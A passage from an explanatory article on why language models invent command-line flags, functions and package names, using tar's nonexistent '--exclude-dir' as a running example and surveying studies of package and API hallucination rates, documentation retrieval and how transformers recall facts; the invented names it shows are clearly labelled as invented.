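# Why language models invent names, command-line flags and API details they only partly remember

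## What an invented flag or function is

An *invented name* is a flag, function, parameter or package that a large language model presents as real, although the tool or version concerned does not have it. The name looks right and often follows the naming habits of the real software, but a command or code that uses it usually fails when someone runs it. Researchers classify this as a form of hallucination, a broad term for plausible output with no basis in fact.

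The Unix programs grep, which searches files for text, and tar, which packs files into a single archive, can both skip a directory, such as one named `build`. In grep the option for this is `--exclude-dir`, as GNU's *File and Directory Selection* documents (GNU is the project behind the common versions of both programs). GNU's *Excluding Some Files* describes thirteen tar options that begin with `--exclude`, including `--exclude-from`, `--exclude-vcs` and `--exclude-caches`, but not `--exclude-dir`. In tar, plain `--exclude` does the job, because its pattern applies to any file or archive member, including directories. Suppose a model writes `tar --exclude-dir=build -cf site.tar site`. The invented option has the right purpose but the wrong name. A person who knew grep well and tar badly might make the same guess, because the two programs share `--exclude` and `--exclude-from`.

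### How a model writes text

A language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and these probabilities together form the next-token distribution. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a model that, given "so long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In another of the textbook's examples, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. A flag such as `--exclude-dir` usually takes several tokens, perhaps `--`, `exclude` and `-dir`, though the split varies between models.

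The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a likely first token, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next one. Each step uses P(w_i | w_<i), the probability of token i given every token before it, including those the model has just produced. The loop never changes an earlier token. After writing `--exclude` in a tar command, the model could continue with `=`, which would be correct, or with `-from`, `-vcs` or `-dir`.

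There are two basic ways of picking. Greedy decoding, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, define it, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so that "the" would follow "so long and thanks for" about one time in three. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. In the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides the formula is

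P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where s(w) is the model's raw score for token w and the sum runs over all tokens w′. If the four words above were the only candidates, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would raise "all" from 44 to 58 per cent and cut "that" from 8 to 2. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

Unlucky sampling can't be the whole explanation for invented names, because models also invent them when decoding always picks the token they rank highest. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, cite 2025 work by Spracklen and colleagues in which models still invented package names under greedy decoding. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, ran 16 of their 17 models at temperature 0, and one of those 16 still called a Java method that does not exist, on a task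 that real methods could have solved.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a large body of text, and training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Training on a sentence that names the author of *A Room of One's Own* makes the model more likely to produce "Virginia Woolf" in similar contexts. What a model has stored in its weights, and can use without looking anything up, is its parametric memory. Any copies of the tar manual in the training text also changed the weights, but those small changes are spread among billions of numbers, and the model has no separate list of options to consult. If a user pastes a manual page into the prompt, the model can copy from it.

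### Inside the transformer

The standard design for large language models is the transformer. For each token position, it keeps an internal state, a list of numbers (512 in the original 2017 design). The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of these models, calls this state the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list that represents the token itself, and then passes through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025). Each block contains attention heads and an MLP layer, which read the state and add their output to it.

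Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head compares the current position i with itself and every earlier position, turns the comparisons into weights α that sum to 1, and computes a weighted mixture, Σ α_ij v_j, where v_j is the information from position j. In the textbook's sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the state at "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun could mean. In the tar command, attention lets the word `tar`, at the start of the line, influence the end of the flag.

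An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which the textbook calls a feedforward layer, works on each position separately. It expands the state into a longer list, sets the negative entries to zero (the ReLU step) and compresses the result to its old length: FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where the W's and b's are weights from training. After the last block, one more matrix turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the next-token distribution. Because each head and layer adds its output to the state, researchers can try to measure how much a single one raises or lowers a particular token's score.

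### Why exact strings are unforgiving

A model generates flags the same way it generates ordinary phrases, but flags have to be exact because a program reads them. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that people interpret natural language, whereas a machine has to parse code without ambiguity. If a model divides its probability among "skip", "leave out" and "omit", any of the three will do in a sentence. But grep's option for skipping directories is `--exclude-dir`, and grep rejects `--skip-dir`, `--omit-dir` and `--exclude-directory`, though all would have been sensible names. A model that remembers exactly what an option does but only roughly how it is spelled can still produce a command that fails.

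tar is slightly more forgiving than that. It accepts an abbreviation when only one option fits, so that `--cre` works for `--create`, according to GNU's *Long Option Style* (2023). By that rule `--exclude-backup`, without its final s, should work, because only `--exclude-backups` begins that way. The same slip in `--exclude-cache` matches three options, and tar rejects it as ambiguous. `--exclude-dir` abbreviates nothing at all. It counts as bad usage, a kind of failure that tar, by GNU's account, should always report clearly on its error output.

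An error message is the better outcome, because the user learns at once that something is wrong, but some mistakes don't produce one. According to GNU, earlier versions of tar used the name `--exclude` for the option now called `--exclude-from`. Someone following a text from that period might write `--exclude=skip.txt`, where `skip.txt` is a file full of patterns. Today tar would exclude only files named `skip.txt` and pack everything else without an error message. This kind of silent failure can happen even when every name in the command is real.

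### Telling an invented name from a bug

Dasu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing the libraries, algorithms and facts it relies on. A quicksort with a wrong partition bound is a bug, because the algorithm exists and the debugger only has to correct one boundary condition. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because no such module exists and the debugger would have to replace it with something else.

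tar offers a similar pair. The command `tar -c -f archive.tar --exclude *.o directory` can go wrong because the shell may expand the unquoted asterisk before tar sees it, and a pair of quotation marks repairs it. No quoting or reordering will rescue `--exclude-dir=build`.

Some cases are hard to classify because a model may choose a function that exists but does not suit the purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement under some interpretation, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. For example, tar's `--exclude-caches` looks for directories that contain a tag file named `CACHEDIR.TAG`. A model that recommends it for skipping every directory named `cache` has invented behaviour for a real flag.

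Miranda-Pena and colleagues define a hallucination as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed, and the tar command fits that definition too. But they also count wrong data types and misrepresented interfaces, many of which a perfect debugger could fix while keeping the function, so the two groups' figures do not measure quite the same thing. Gao and colleagues suggest another criterion, that only hallucinations involve confident generation without foundation. Confidence seems the wrong test. Dasu and colleagues collected responses in which a model warns that something may not exist and then writes code that uses it anyway. The warning does not make the name real, and a person can look up whether the name exists.

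### The forms it takes

Models invent names at every level of a piece of software, and the invented name is often close to a real one. In Dasu and colleagues' tests, a model made up a method called `delayedRun` for Java's `CompletableFuture` class. OpenJDK's *Class CompletableFuture* documents a real method in that class called `delayedExecutor`.

| Form | Invented name | Nearby real name |
|---|---|---|
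| Flag | `-Zsecure-runtime` for rustc, the Rust compiler | other experimental `-Z` flags |
| Function or method | `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` in Java | `delayedExecutor` |
| Parameter | `sorted(xs, descending=True)` in Python (constructed) | `reverse=True` |
| Package | `serde_ultra` for Rust | `serde` |
| Header file | `openssl/rsa_fastfactor.h` in C | `openssl/rsa.h` |
| Name from another version | `--exclude-from` in an early tar | `--exclude`, as it then was |
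| Name from a sibling tool | `tar --exclude-dir` (constructed) | `--exclude` in tar |

Dasu and colleagues also tested libraries from another programming language and made-up version numbers. One invented detail tends to lead to more. When asked about `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that nobody had published, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, a usage example and configuration options.

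In that study, the researchers put most of the false names in their requests themselves, to see whether a model would object. Accepting a false name is a different error from producing one unprompted, as happened with `delayedRun` and happens in the tar example. A model might be good at avoiding one of these errors but not the other.

### Three states behind one wrong flag

At least three different states inside a model could produce the incorrect command `tar --exclude-dir=build`, and the output would be the same in each case.

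The model may never have learned the right name, perhaps because the training text lacked it or contained it too rarely. This is the obvious explanation to consider for a company's internal library, and Gao and colleagues name private code as a setting where hallucination is more likely. The explanation is hard to believe for an option as common as tar's `--exclude`.

In the second state, the model's weights store the name, but the request does not lead the model to retrieve it. The model might correctly complete a sentence from the manual when given the first half, yet write grep's flag instead when a user asks for the same thing in other words. Researchers call the storage *encoding* and the successful retrieval *recall*, and they can measure the two separately.

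It is also possible that the model has the right name available and writes the wrong one anyway. For example, it may write a tar command with `--exclude-dir`, then answer correctly when the user asks whether tar has that option. Dasu and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which the model warns about a name in the request and then writes the code anyway. They conclude that many of the remaining failures "are not knowledge gaps". These responses show that the model doubted the name it was given, but not that it could have produced the right one.

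The remedy depends on why the model got the name wrong. If it never learned the name, only documentation or saying that it doesn't know will help. If it stored the name but failed to recall it, rewording the question may be enough. If it knew the name but miswrote it, checking the finished command may catch the mistake. A user can try to tell these cases apart by rephrasing the question, supplying the start of the manual entry, or asking directly whether the flag exists. If the model produces the right name unaided under any wording, it probably had the name stored. If it never does, the user still can't tell whether it was stored, because an untried wording might have worked.

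Manuals list only the options that exist, so nothing in the tar manual's section on excluding files rules out `--exclude-dir`. Even a model with perfect recall of all thirteen real options would have to infer that there is no fourteenth from never having seen one. That inference is fair for a program as heavily documented as tar. It is much weaker for an obscure tool whose manual appeared once in the training text, because a flag the model has never seen may exist even though nobody wrote about it.

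## Which names code models invent, and how often

Most of the evidence on invented names concerns packages, because they are the easiest to count. The main registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, are public, so a researcher can look up every package a model mentions. There is less evidence on functions and parameters, and very little on flags.

### Invented packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code for *We Have a Package for You!*, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. About half the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of widely used packages, so a suitable real package existed for each of those tasks. The researchers put no false names in the requests, so the models came up with any invented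 names themselves.

Import statements don't always show which packages a piece of code needs, because they name modules, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, a Python program with the line `import yaml` needs the package PyYAML. The researchers collected package names in three ways. They searched for install commands, which appeared in only 7 per cent of the output. They also showed each code sample to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. Finally, they asked the same model which packages the original task would require.

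The models generated 2.23 million package names, and 19.7 per cent of these were for packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7 per cent for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. Because install commands were so rare, most of the names probably came from the two direct questions. The figures may therefore reflect how models recommend packages more than the code they write.

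Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Invented names accounted for 3.63 per cent of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 in between. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as Gemini, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among the strongest. The lowest rate had hardly changed since GPT-4 Turbo, but that comparison is less certain because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements and did not question the models afterwards.

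The ranking of the models also depends on whether one counts mentions or responses. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented names per mention, but it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the requests. Its rate per response was the lowest of the five models, at 2.15 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was the highest, at 3.39 per cent.

Much smaller models still often invent package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7 per cent for eight models writing Python. One of them, with 1.5 billion weights, produced 100,896 package names, of which 48,330 did not exist. The average would have been 32.3 per cent if the researchers had counted modules from Python's standard library, which need no installation, as missing packages. Churilov made a similar correction. Earlier versions of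 that study reported rates about a quarter higher, and the largest single reason was that they counted correct import statements as errors when the module name differed from the package name. Differences of this size support Gao and colleagues' call for common evaluation protocols.

A registry lookup can also miss invented names. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models made up already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes, some of which attackers may have created.

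The two large studies got opposite results for Python and JavaScript. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript, 21.3 per cent compared with 15.8 per cent in Python. In the 2026 study, all five models invented more in Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, invented 5.13 per cent of its Python package names and 1.67 per cent of its JavaScript ones. Churilov suggests that Python's package names follow less regular conventions, so there are more plausible wrong names to invent. This is a guess, and the studies' different ways of collecting names could explain part of the reversal.

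Models invent more names when the subject is newer. Spracklen and colleagues separated questions and packages that were popular in 2023 from older ones, and every model invented more Python packages for the recent set. The models Churilov tested came out two to three years later and still did worse on the 2023 material (3.10 per cent against 2.28 for the Stack Overflow questions). Their training data presumably covered these subjects, though perhaps less often than the older ones, so an early training cutoff may not fully explain the difference.

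### Whether the same name comes back

Spracklen and colleagues tested how reliably a model repeats an invented name by rerunning 500 Python requests that had produced one, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 per cent of the requests, in none for 39 per cent, and in some but not all for the other 18 per cent.

Chance is a poor explanation for the invented names that returned every time, though it could account for those that never returned. The effects of the sampling settings also suggest that chance is not the main cause. For the GPT models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference, although rates climbed steeply above 1 and GPT-3.5 reached 31.8 per cent at the maximum temperature of 2. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens slightly increased invention on average.

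The researchers also gave four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75 per cent of the time, even about names they had made up. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. So models produce at least some invented names despite having information that counts against them.

Different models mostly invent different names, but the few they share are the ones they use most. In the 2024 data, 81 per cent of the distinct invented names came from only one model each. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names. These are under 5 per cent of the 2,282 distinct names but about 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names.

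Four of the 104 names belong to Ember, a JavaScript framework. Churilov's example of the pattern is `@ember/service`, a real module that code can import. Ember ships it inside the main package, so it has no npm package of its own, and a model that tries to install it is using a real name in the wrong place. Similarly, `--exclude-dir` is a real flag, but tar doesn't have it. Churilov suggests that models from rival companies converge on such names because they learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name, and because they extend the same naming conventions too far.

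Spracklen and colleagues measured how close invented names are to real ones using edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Of 76,489 invented Python names, 13.4 per cent were one or two edits from the nearest real package, 37.9 per cent were three to five edits away, and 48.6 per cent were six or more. The researchers conclude that most invented names are not misspellings, which seems right. But a name can be many edits from a real one and still be based on it. `--exclude-dir` is four edits from `--exclude`, and `serde_ultra` is six from `serde`, yet both clearly extend the real name.

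Of the invented Python package names, 8.7 per cent matched valid packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. Only 0.17 per cent belonged to packages that had once existed on PyPI and later disappeared, so outdated training data explains very few of the invented names.

### Functions and parameters

Models can also invent functions for real packages. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 programming questions about Python, R, Scala and Elixir, each with two follow-ups. Another model with web search then checked each response for packages, functions and parameters that do not exist. The researchers give `pandas.read_jsonl` as an example of an invented function, since the data library pandas has no function by that name. An example of an invented parameter is `ignore_comments=True` in Python's `json.loads`.

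Claude Opus 4.5 made at least one such error in 25.7 per cent of its responses, and GPT-5.2 did so in 36.8 per cent, or 32.2 per cent with extended reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode reached 74.6 per cent. These rates are far higher than the package rates, but they count every response with even one bad function call, and a long response may contain dozens of calls.

The questions are also hard. They follow patterns from Krishna and colleagues' *Importing Phantoms* (2025), one of which asks for five libraries that perform a given task. A question in *HalluHard* asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for servers to pass information to one another. If only three exist, a model that lists five has to make up two.

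Invented function calls outnumbered invented imports and install commands. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because names appear all over the web, while the details of how a function behaves appear mainly in full documentation. A simpler possible explanation is that a program may import four packages but call forty functions, which gives a model many more chances to get a function wrong. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

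Extended reasoning cut GPT-5's overall rate from 50.3 to 41.2 per cent, but in Python the rate rose from 28.7 to 34.7 per cent. Over the course of a conversation, rates fell in programming but rose in the study's legal, medical and research questions. Fan and colleagues noticed that the programming conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to a particular function or bug, which gave the models fewer opportunities to invent details.

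Python had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in 16 of the 17 model configurations. For DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, the rate was 48.7 per cent in Python and 82.7 per cent in Elixir, a much less common language. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models invent more when the subject is rare. But languages differ in many other ways, so a better test would keep the language fixed and vary only how common the function is.

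### Rare functions, and what documentation does

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions through which a program uses a library or service, though programmers often call a single function an API too. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks, each of which needs one particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt contains the necessary imports and a comment describing the purpose, then stops just before the call.

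The researchers measured rarity by counting how often each function appeared in The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code for training models. They checked each answer by building a dummy function with the same parameters as the real one and testing whether Python would accept the model's call. This test catches missing arguments as well as invented ones. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for four of the models.

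| Model | Over 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.0 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8 | 57.3 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2 | 70.0 | 34.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.7 | 78.7 | 38.6 |

Even the smallest model here handled common functions fairly well. A larger model helped most with less common ones. DeepSeekCoder's 33B version scored 11 points higher than its 1.3B version on common functions, 47 points higher on the middle group and 30 points higher on the rarest. All these models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. A failure could also mean that the model invented a function, called the wrong real one, or called the right one incorrectly. Still, scores fall steeply from left to right in every row, and because the benchmark bases frequency on how often functions appear in code, rarity in training is the most likely cause.

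Documentation can prevent many invalid calls. When Jain and colleagues always supplied the right documentation to StarCoder2-3B, a small model, the share of its calls that were valid rose from 41.8 to 88.8 per cent. Supplying only the function's name helped much less, raising the share to 52.7 per cent, while the name with a list of arguments raised it to 86.8 per cent.

In practice, a search may return the wrong page. The researchers simulated this by giving GPT-4o a single result from a search tool that included the right documentation only half the time. Valid calls to the rarest functions rose from 38.6 to 47.9 per cent, but valid calls to common functions fell from 93.7 to 54.6 per cent. Irrelevant documentation led the model to make errors on common functions that it could otherwise call correctly.

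A more selective method avoided most of the damage. The model first drafted a call. The system then searched only if the function was missing from an index of real functions or the model had given any token in its name a probability below 0.8. With this method, GPT-4o made valid calls to 94.2 per cent of the common functions and 55.4 per cent of the rarest.

Web search and retrieval have reduced hallucinations in some newer models but not all. In *HalluHard*, web search cut the share of programming responses with hallucinations from 32.2 to 15.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but the share rose from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found that retrieval cut the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent across eight models.

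### False names that the user supplies

The benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, which mostly tests whether models accept planted names, has 270 impossible requests and 91 similar controls that can be fulfilled. For example, a control might replace an invented Rust package with a real one that does the same job. The researchers gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 and 671 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 138.

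The models hallucinated on 54 per cent of the impossible requests and refused 31 per cent. They gave a sound answer to the remaining 15 per cent without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelt name. They were rarely too cautious, refusing just one of 1,547 control requests.

Some of the impossible requests were for tasks that no program could perform, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked for a package, function, protocol or compiler flag that could exist but doesn't. Larger models did much better on the impossible tasks than on the nonexistent names, as these hallucination rates show (in per cent, by billions of weights).

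| Request | Up to 7 | 14 to 32 | 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 84 | 49 | 32 |
| Plausible but nonexistent name | 88 | 71 | 61 |
| npm and Rust packages only | 100 | 90 | 85 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in size. The version with 21 billion weights accepted 79 per cent of the nonexistent names, and the version with 117 billion accepted 80 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model in the study, accepted all 22 invented npm and Rust packages, although another large model, MiniMax-M3, accepted only 31 per cent of nonexistent names. Size alone evidently does not stop models from accepting invented names, but the measured trend across the 17 models is uncertain. The models up to 32 billion weights ran in a compressed form and the larger ones did not, which could make size look more helpful than it is.

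The models caught 86 per cent of misspelt package names, but they accepted invented npm packages with well-formed names 94 per cent of the time. A misspelling has an obvious real counterpart that the model can recall, whereas `express-fastrouter` has none and looks like many real packages. In Churilov's study, however, 54 of the 104 names that all the models invented were a single edit from a registered package. Models thus seem to be better at spotting a slightly wrong name in a request than at avoiding one in their own code, though the two studies tested mostly different models.

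Acceptance also varied by ecosystem. The models accepted 87 per cent of invented Rust packages, 76 per cent of C header files, 63 per cent of both Go modules and PyPI packages, and 33 per cent of Java functions and classes. They accepted invented npm packages much more often than invented PyPI packages, although Churilov found fewer spontaneous inventions in JavaScript than in Python. The planted names may have been more convincing for some languages than for others.

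Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64 per cent of requests for an internal documentation example and on 43 per cent of requests from someone learning the language. Each task appeared in only one wording, so some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks.

The control requests had real solutions, so the responses to them show roughly how often models invent names spontaneously. About 3 per cent of these responses installed, imported or called something that does not exist. That is close to Churilov's rates per response, although the models and tasks differ.

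Fan and colleagues found nearly the opposite behaviour outside programming. They asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to guess about the real items and abstain on the invented ones. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, while a fictional one leaves none. Models might still guess about an invented package because its name consists of familiar pieces. The form of the request could matter as well, since a model that has to write code has less opportunity to abstain.

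### The missing measurement for flags

There seems to be no published rate for how often current models invent command-line flags. Dasu and colleagues included fictional build flags in their requests to models, but they show the result only as a bar in a chart, with no percentage. Even an exact percentage would measure how often models accept a fictional flag rather than how often they invent one, because the request supplied the flag. In their one detailed example, 16 of the 17 models treated the fictional flag `-Zsecure-runtime` as real. The larger gpt-oss model described the flag as unstable, gave commands for installing the experimental version of the Rust compiler that it supposedly needed, and added a troubleshooting table.

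Models sometimes invent flags spontaneously. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) describes a prototype that used language models to attack a test network. Its logs contained a nonexistent parameter, `--dev eth1`, which a model had added to make a tool use the laboratory's network card. Other commands failed because the model left out a required option or misunderstood a complicated syntax, so the prototype's overall failure rate doesn't measure how often models invent flags.

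Command-line flags probably resemble function parameters, since both are exact strings that people look up in documentation, so models probably get rare flags wrong more often than common ones. This is an extrapolation from the results for code, and nobody appears to have tested it by counting how often each flag occurs in training data.

Part of the difficulty is that flags have no central registry like PyPI. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a checker that builds its own list of flags for each tool from the manual page and built-in help. The lists covered 91.1 per cent of real flags, and all 198 of the checker's false alarms were real flags missing from the lists. The researchers made the test's invalid commands by altering valid ones, so the test does not measure how often a model would write them.

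Even a complete list of valid flags would not show whether a flag is right for the job. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark for command-line security tools, reports errors that reviewers found in its own reference answers. One task was to run git in a particular directory, which requires `-C`. The reference answer instead used `--work-tree`, a real option that changes a different setting.

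## How training stores a rare name, and why it may not come back

To write the right tar command, a model has to produce one exact string from the program's name and the user's purpose. Researchers have traced this kind of lookup for facts about people, companies and places. We can only infer that their findings apply to flags, which differ from facts like birthplaces in ways that may matter. The research on library versions is more relevant because it tests code directly.

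### How a model looks up a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". Each sentence has a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the missing word is the attribute. They tested two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they chose about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation and measured how much worse its predictions became.

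In the first of the lookup's three steps, the model's early layers gather information about the subject at the position of its last token, here "Music". To see what the state at that position contained, the researchers applied the matrix that normally turns a final state into token scores. For the subject "Chromecast", GPT-J's top tokens included "HDMI", "USB", "Google" and "Android". The MLP layers supply most of this information. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2, the share of related words among the top tokens fell by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

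Next, information about the relation moves to the last position in the sentence, where the model predicts the next token. Blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract the attribute from the subject's enriched state, and blocking that step lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. In 68 per cent of the sentences, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 had the final answer as its top token. That answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads were selecting one item from a large collection.

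In the tar example, the subject is tar, the relation is "the option that skips a directory" and the attribute is `--exclude`. The state at `tar` would first come to include things related to the program, such as archives, compression and perhaps some option names, and attention would later use the purpose to choose among them. The lookup could fail because the state never included tar's option, or because it did but the model selected a string that fits the purpose better, such as grep's `--exclude-dir`.

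Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers, so they can't show which failure is more common. They also looked only at the first token of each answer, for example "Wash" for "Washington". The first token of a flag is often just `--`, which hundreds of other options share, so the model probably recalls most of the flag at later tokens.

Which layers do each job also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important for storing facts in GPT-style models, but found that facts are concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models. The general outline of gathering and then selecting may still apply to current models, but it is risky to assume that they store names in any particular layer.

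### Conventions come before individual names

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a small transformer acquired facts during training. The model had eight layers and 44 million weights, and they trained it on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The biographies expressed these attributes in many different sentences, and the tests used sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so reciting a memorized sentence was not enough.

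The model learned in three phases. In the short first phase, it learned which values are typical. If there were 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, it would end this phase giving each one a probability of about 1 per cent for every person. Its performance then stayed at that level for a long time, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. In the third phase, the model learned which birthplace belonged to whom.

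During the plateau, the model was developing the attention circuits that connect a person's name to the place where the attribute has to appear. To test this, the researchers restarted training with attention patterns taken from a model that had already passed through the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

If flags follow the same order, a model learns naming conventions before it learns the options of a particular tool. It would learn early that long options start with two hyphens, that `--exclude`, `--output` and `--dry-run` are common, and that a hyphen can attach a qualifier such as `-dir` or `-from`. For a tool that rarely appears in the training text, it might not learn much beyond these conventions. The model could then write a convincing flag without knowing which flags the tool has. This would explain why invented names look like real ones, and it fits Churilov's suggestion that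 models extend naming conventions too far.

The analogy is imperfect because conventions often give the right flag, while nobody can work out a birthplace from a person's name. A model that guesses `--help` or `--version` for an unfamiliar program will usually be right. Training therefore rewards guessing flags more than guessing birthplaces, and a correct flag is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than a correct birthplace.

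When a few people appeared much more often than the rest, the plateau became shorter, presumably because the model could build its circuits on the frequent cases and reuse them. But facts about the least frequent people then took longest to learn. Text about software is probably uneven in the same way, with a huge amount about git and very little about most other tools. The git examples may help a model learn how to recall options in general, but an obscure tool's options may still appear too rarely for the model to learn them.

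The model began to make confident errors when it began to learn individual facts. During the plateau before that, its predictions about people outside the training data were suitably vague. Afterwards, it made overconfident wrong predictions about them, though it was less confident than it was about people it had seen. A model that has learned thousands of tools might similarly produce a specific flag for a tool it has never encountered, where a less trained model would have spread its probability over many flags.

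Adding facts later is difficult. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data repaired only part of the damage. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the new facts probably overwrote old ones in the MLP layers. A company that fine-tunes a model on the manual for its internal tools could have the same problem, though a model thousands of times larger may have more room for both old and new facts.

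### Several versions in one memory

In software, unlike in biographies, the right name can change. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated that in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Deprecated functions usually keep working for a while, but after a release removes one, a call to it fails just as a call to an invented name would, at least in that version.

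Public repositories contain code that uses both old and new names, and models train on both. Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, and 28,125 real pieces of code that used one or the other. They cut each piece off just before the call and asked seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, which are now old, to continue it. The models called one of the two functions in only 9 to 23 per cent of cases, partly because other functions could often fit too. Of those calls, 25 to 38 per cent were to the deprecated function.

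That average combines two very different rates. The models chose the deprecated function 70 to 90 per cent of the time in code whose author had used it, but only 9 to 18 per cent of the time in code whose author had used the replacement. So the models had often stored both names, and the surrounding code affected which one they retrieved. The two groups of code mostly used different variables and function calls, which helped the models choose between the names. When a library had only moved a function, as PyTorch did with `lstsq`, the surrounding code looked much the same before and after, and models chose the old name more often.

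The researchers also compared the probabilities of the full names in six open models and found that old names were more likely in old code and new names in new code. A longer name such as `torch.linalg.lstsq` tends to get a lower total probability because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. But length alone can't explain why the preference reversed with the context.

Models still have trouble with library versions. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5.5, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They separated stable functions, which kept the same parameters throughout, from evolving ones, which changed, appeared or disappeared. The tasks included completing a call in real code, naming a function from a description, and listing all of a function's parameters in a given version. The table shows the average scores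 of the best model from each family, and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

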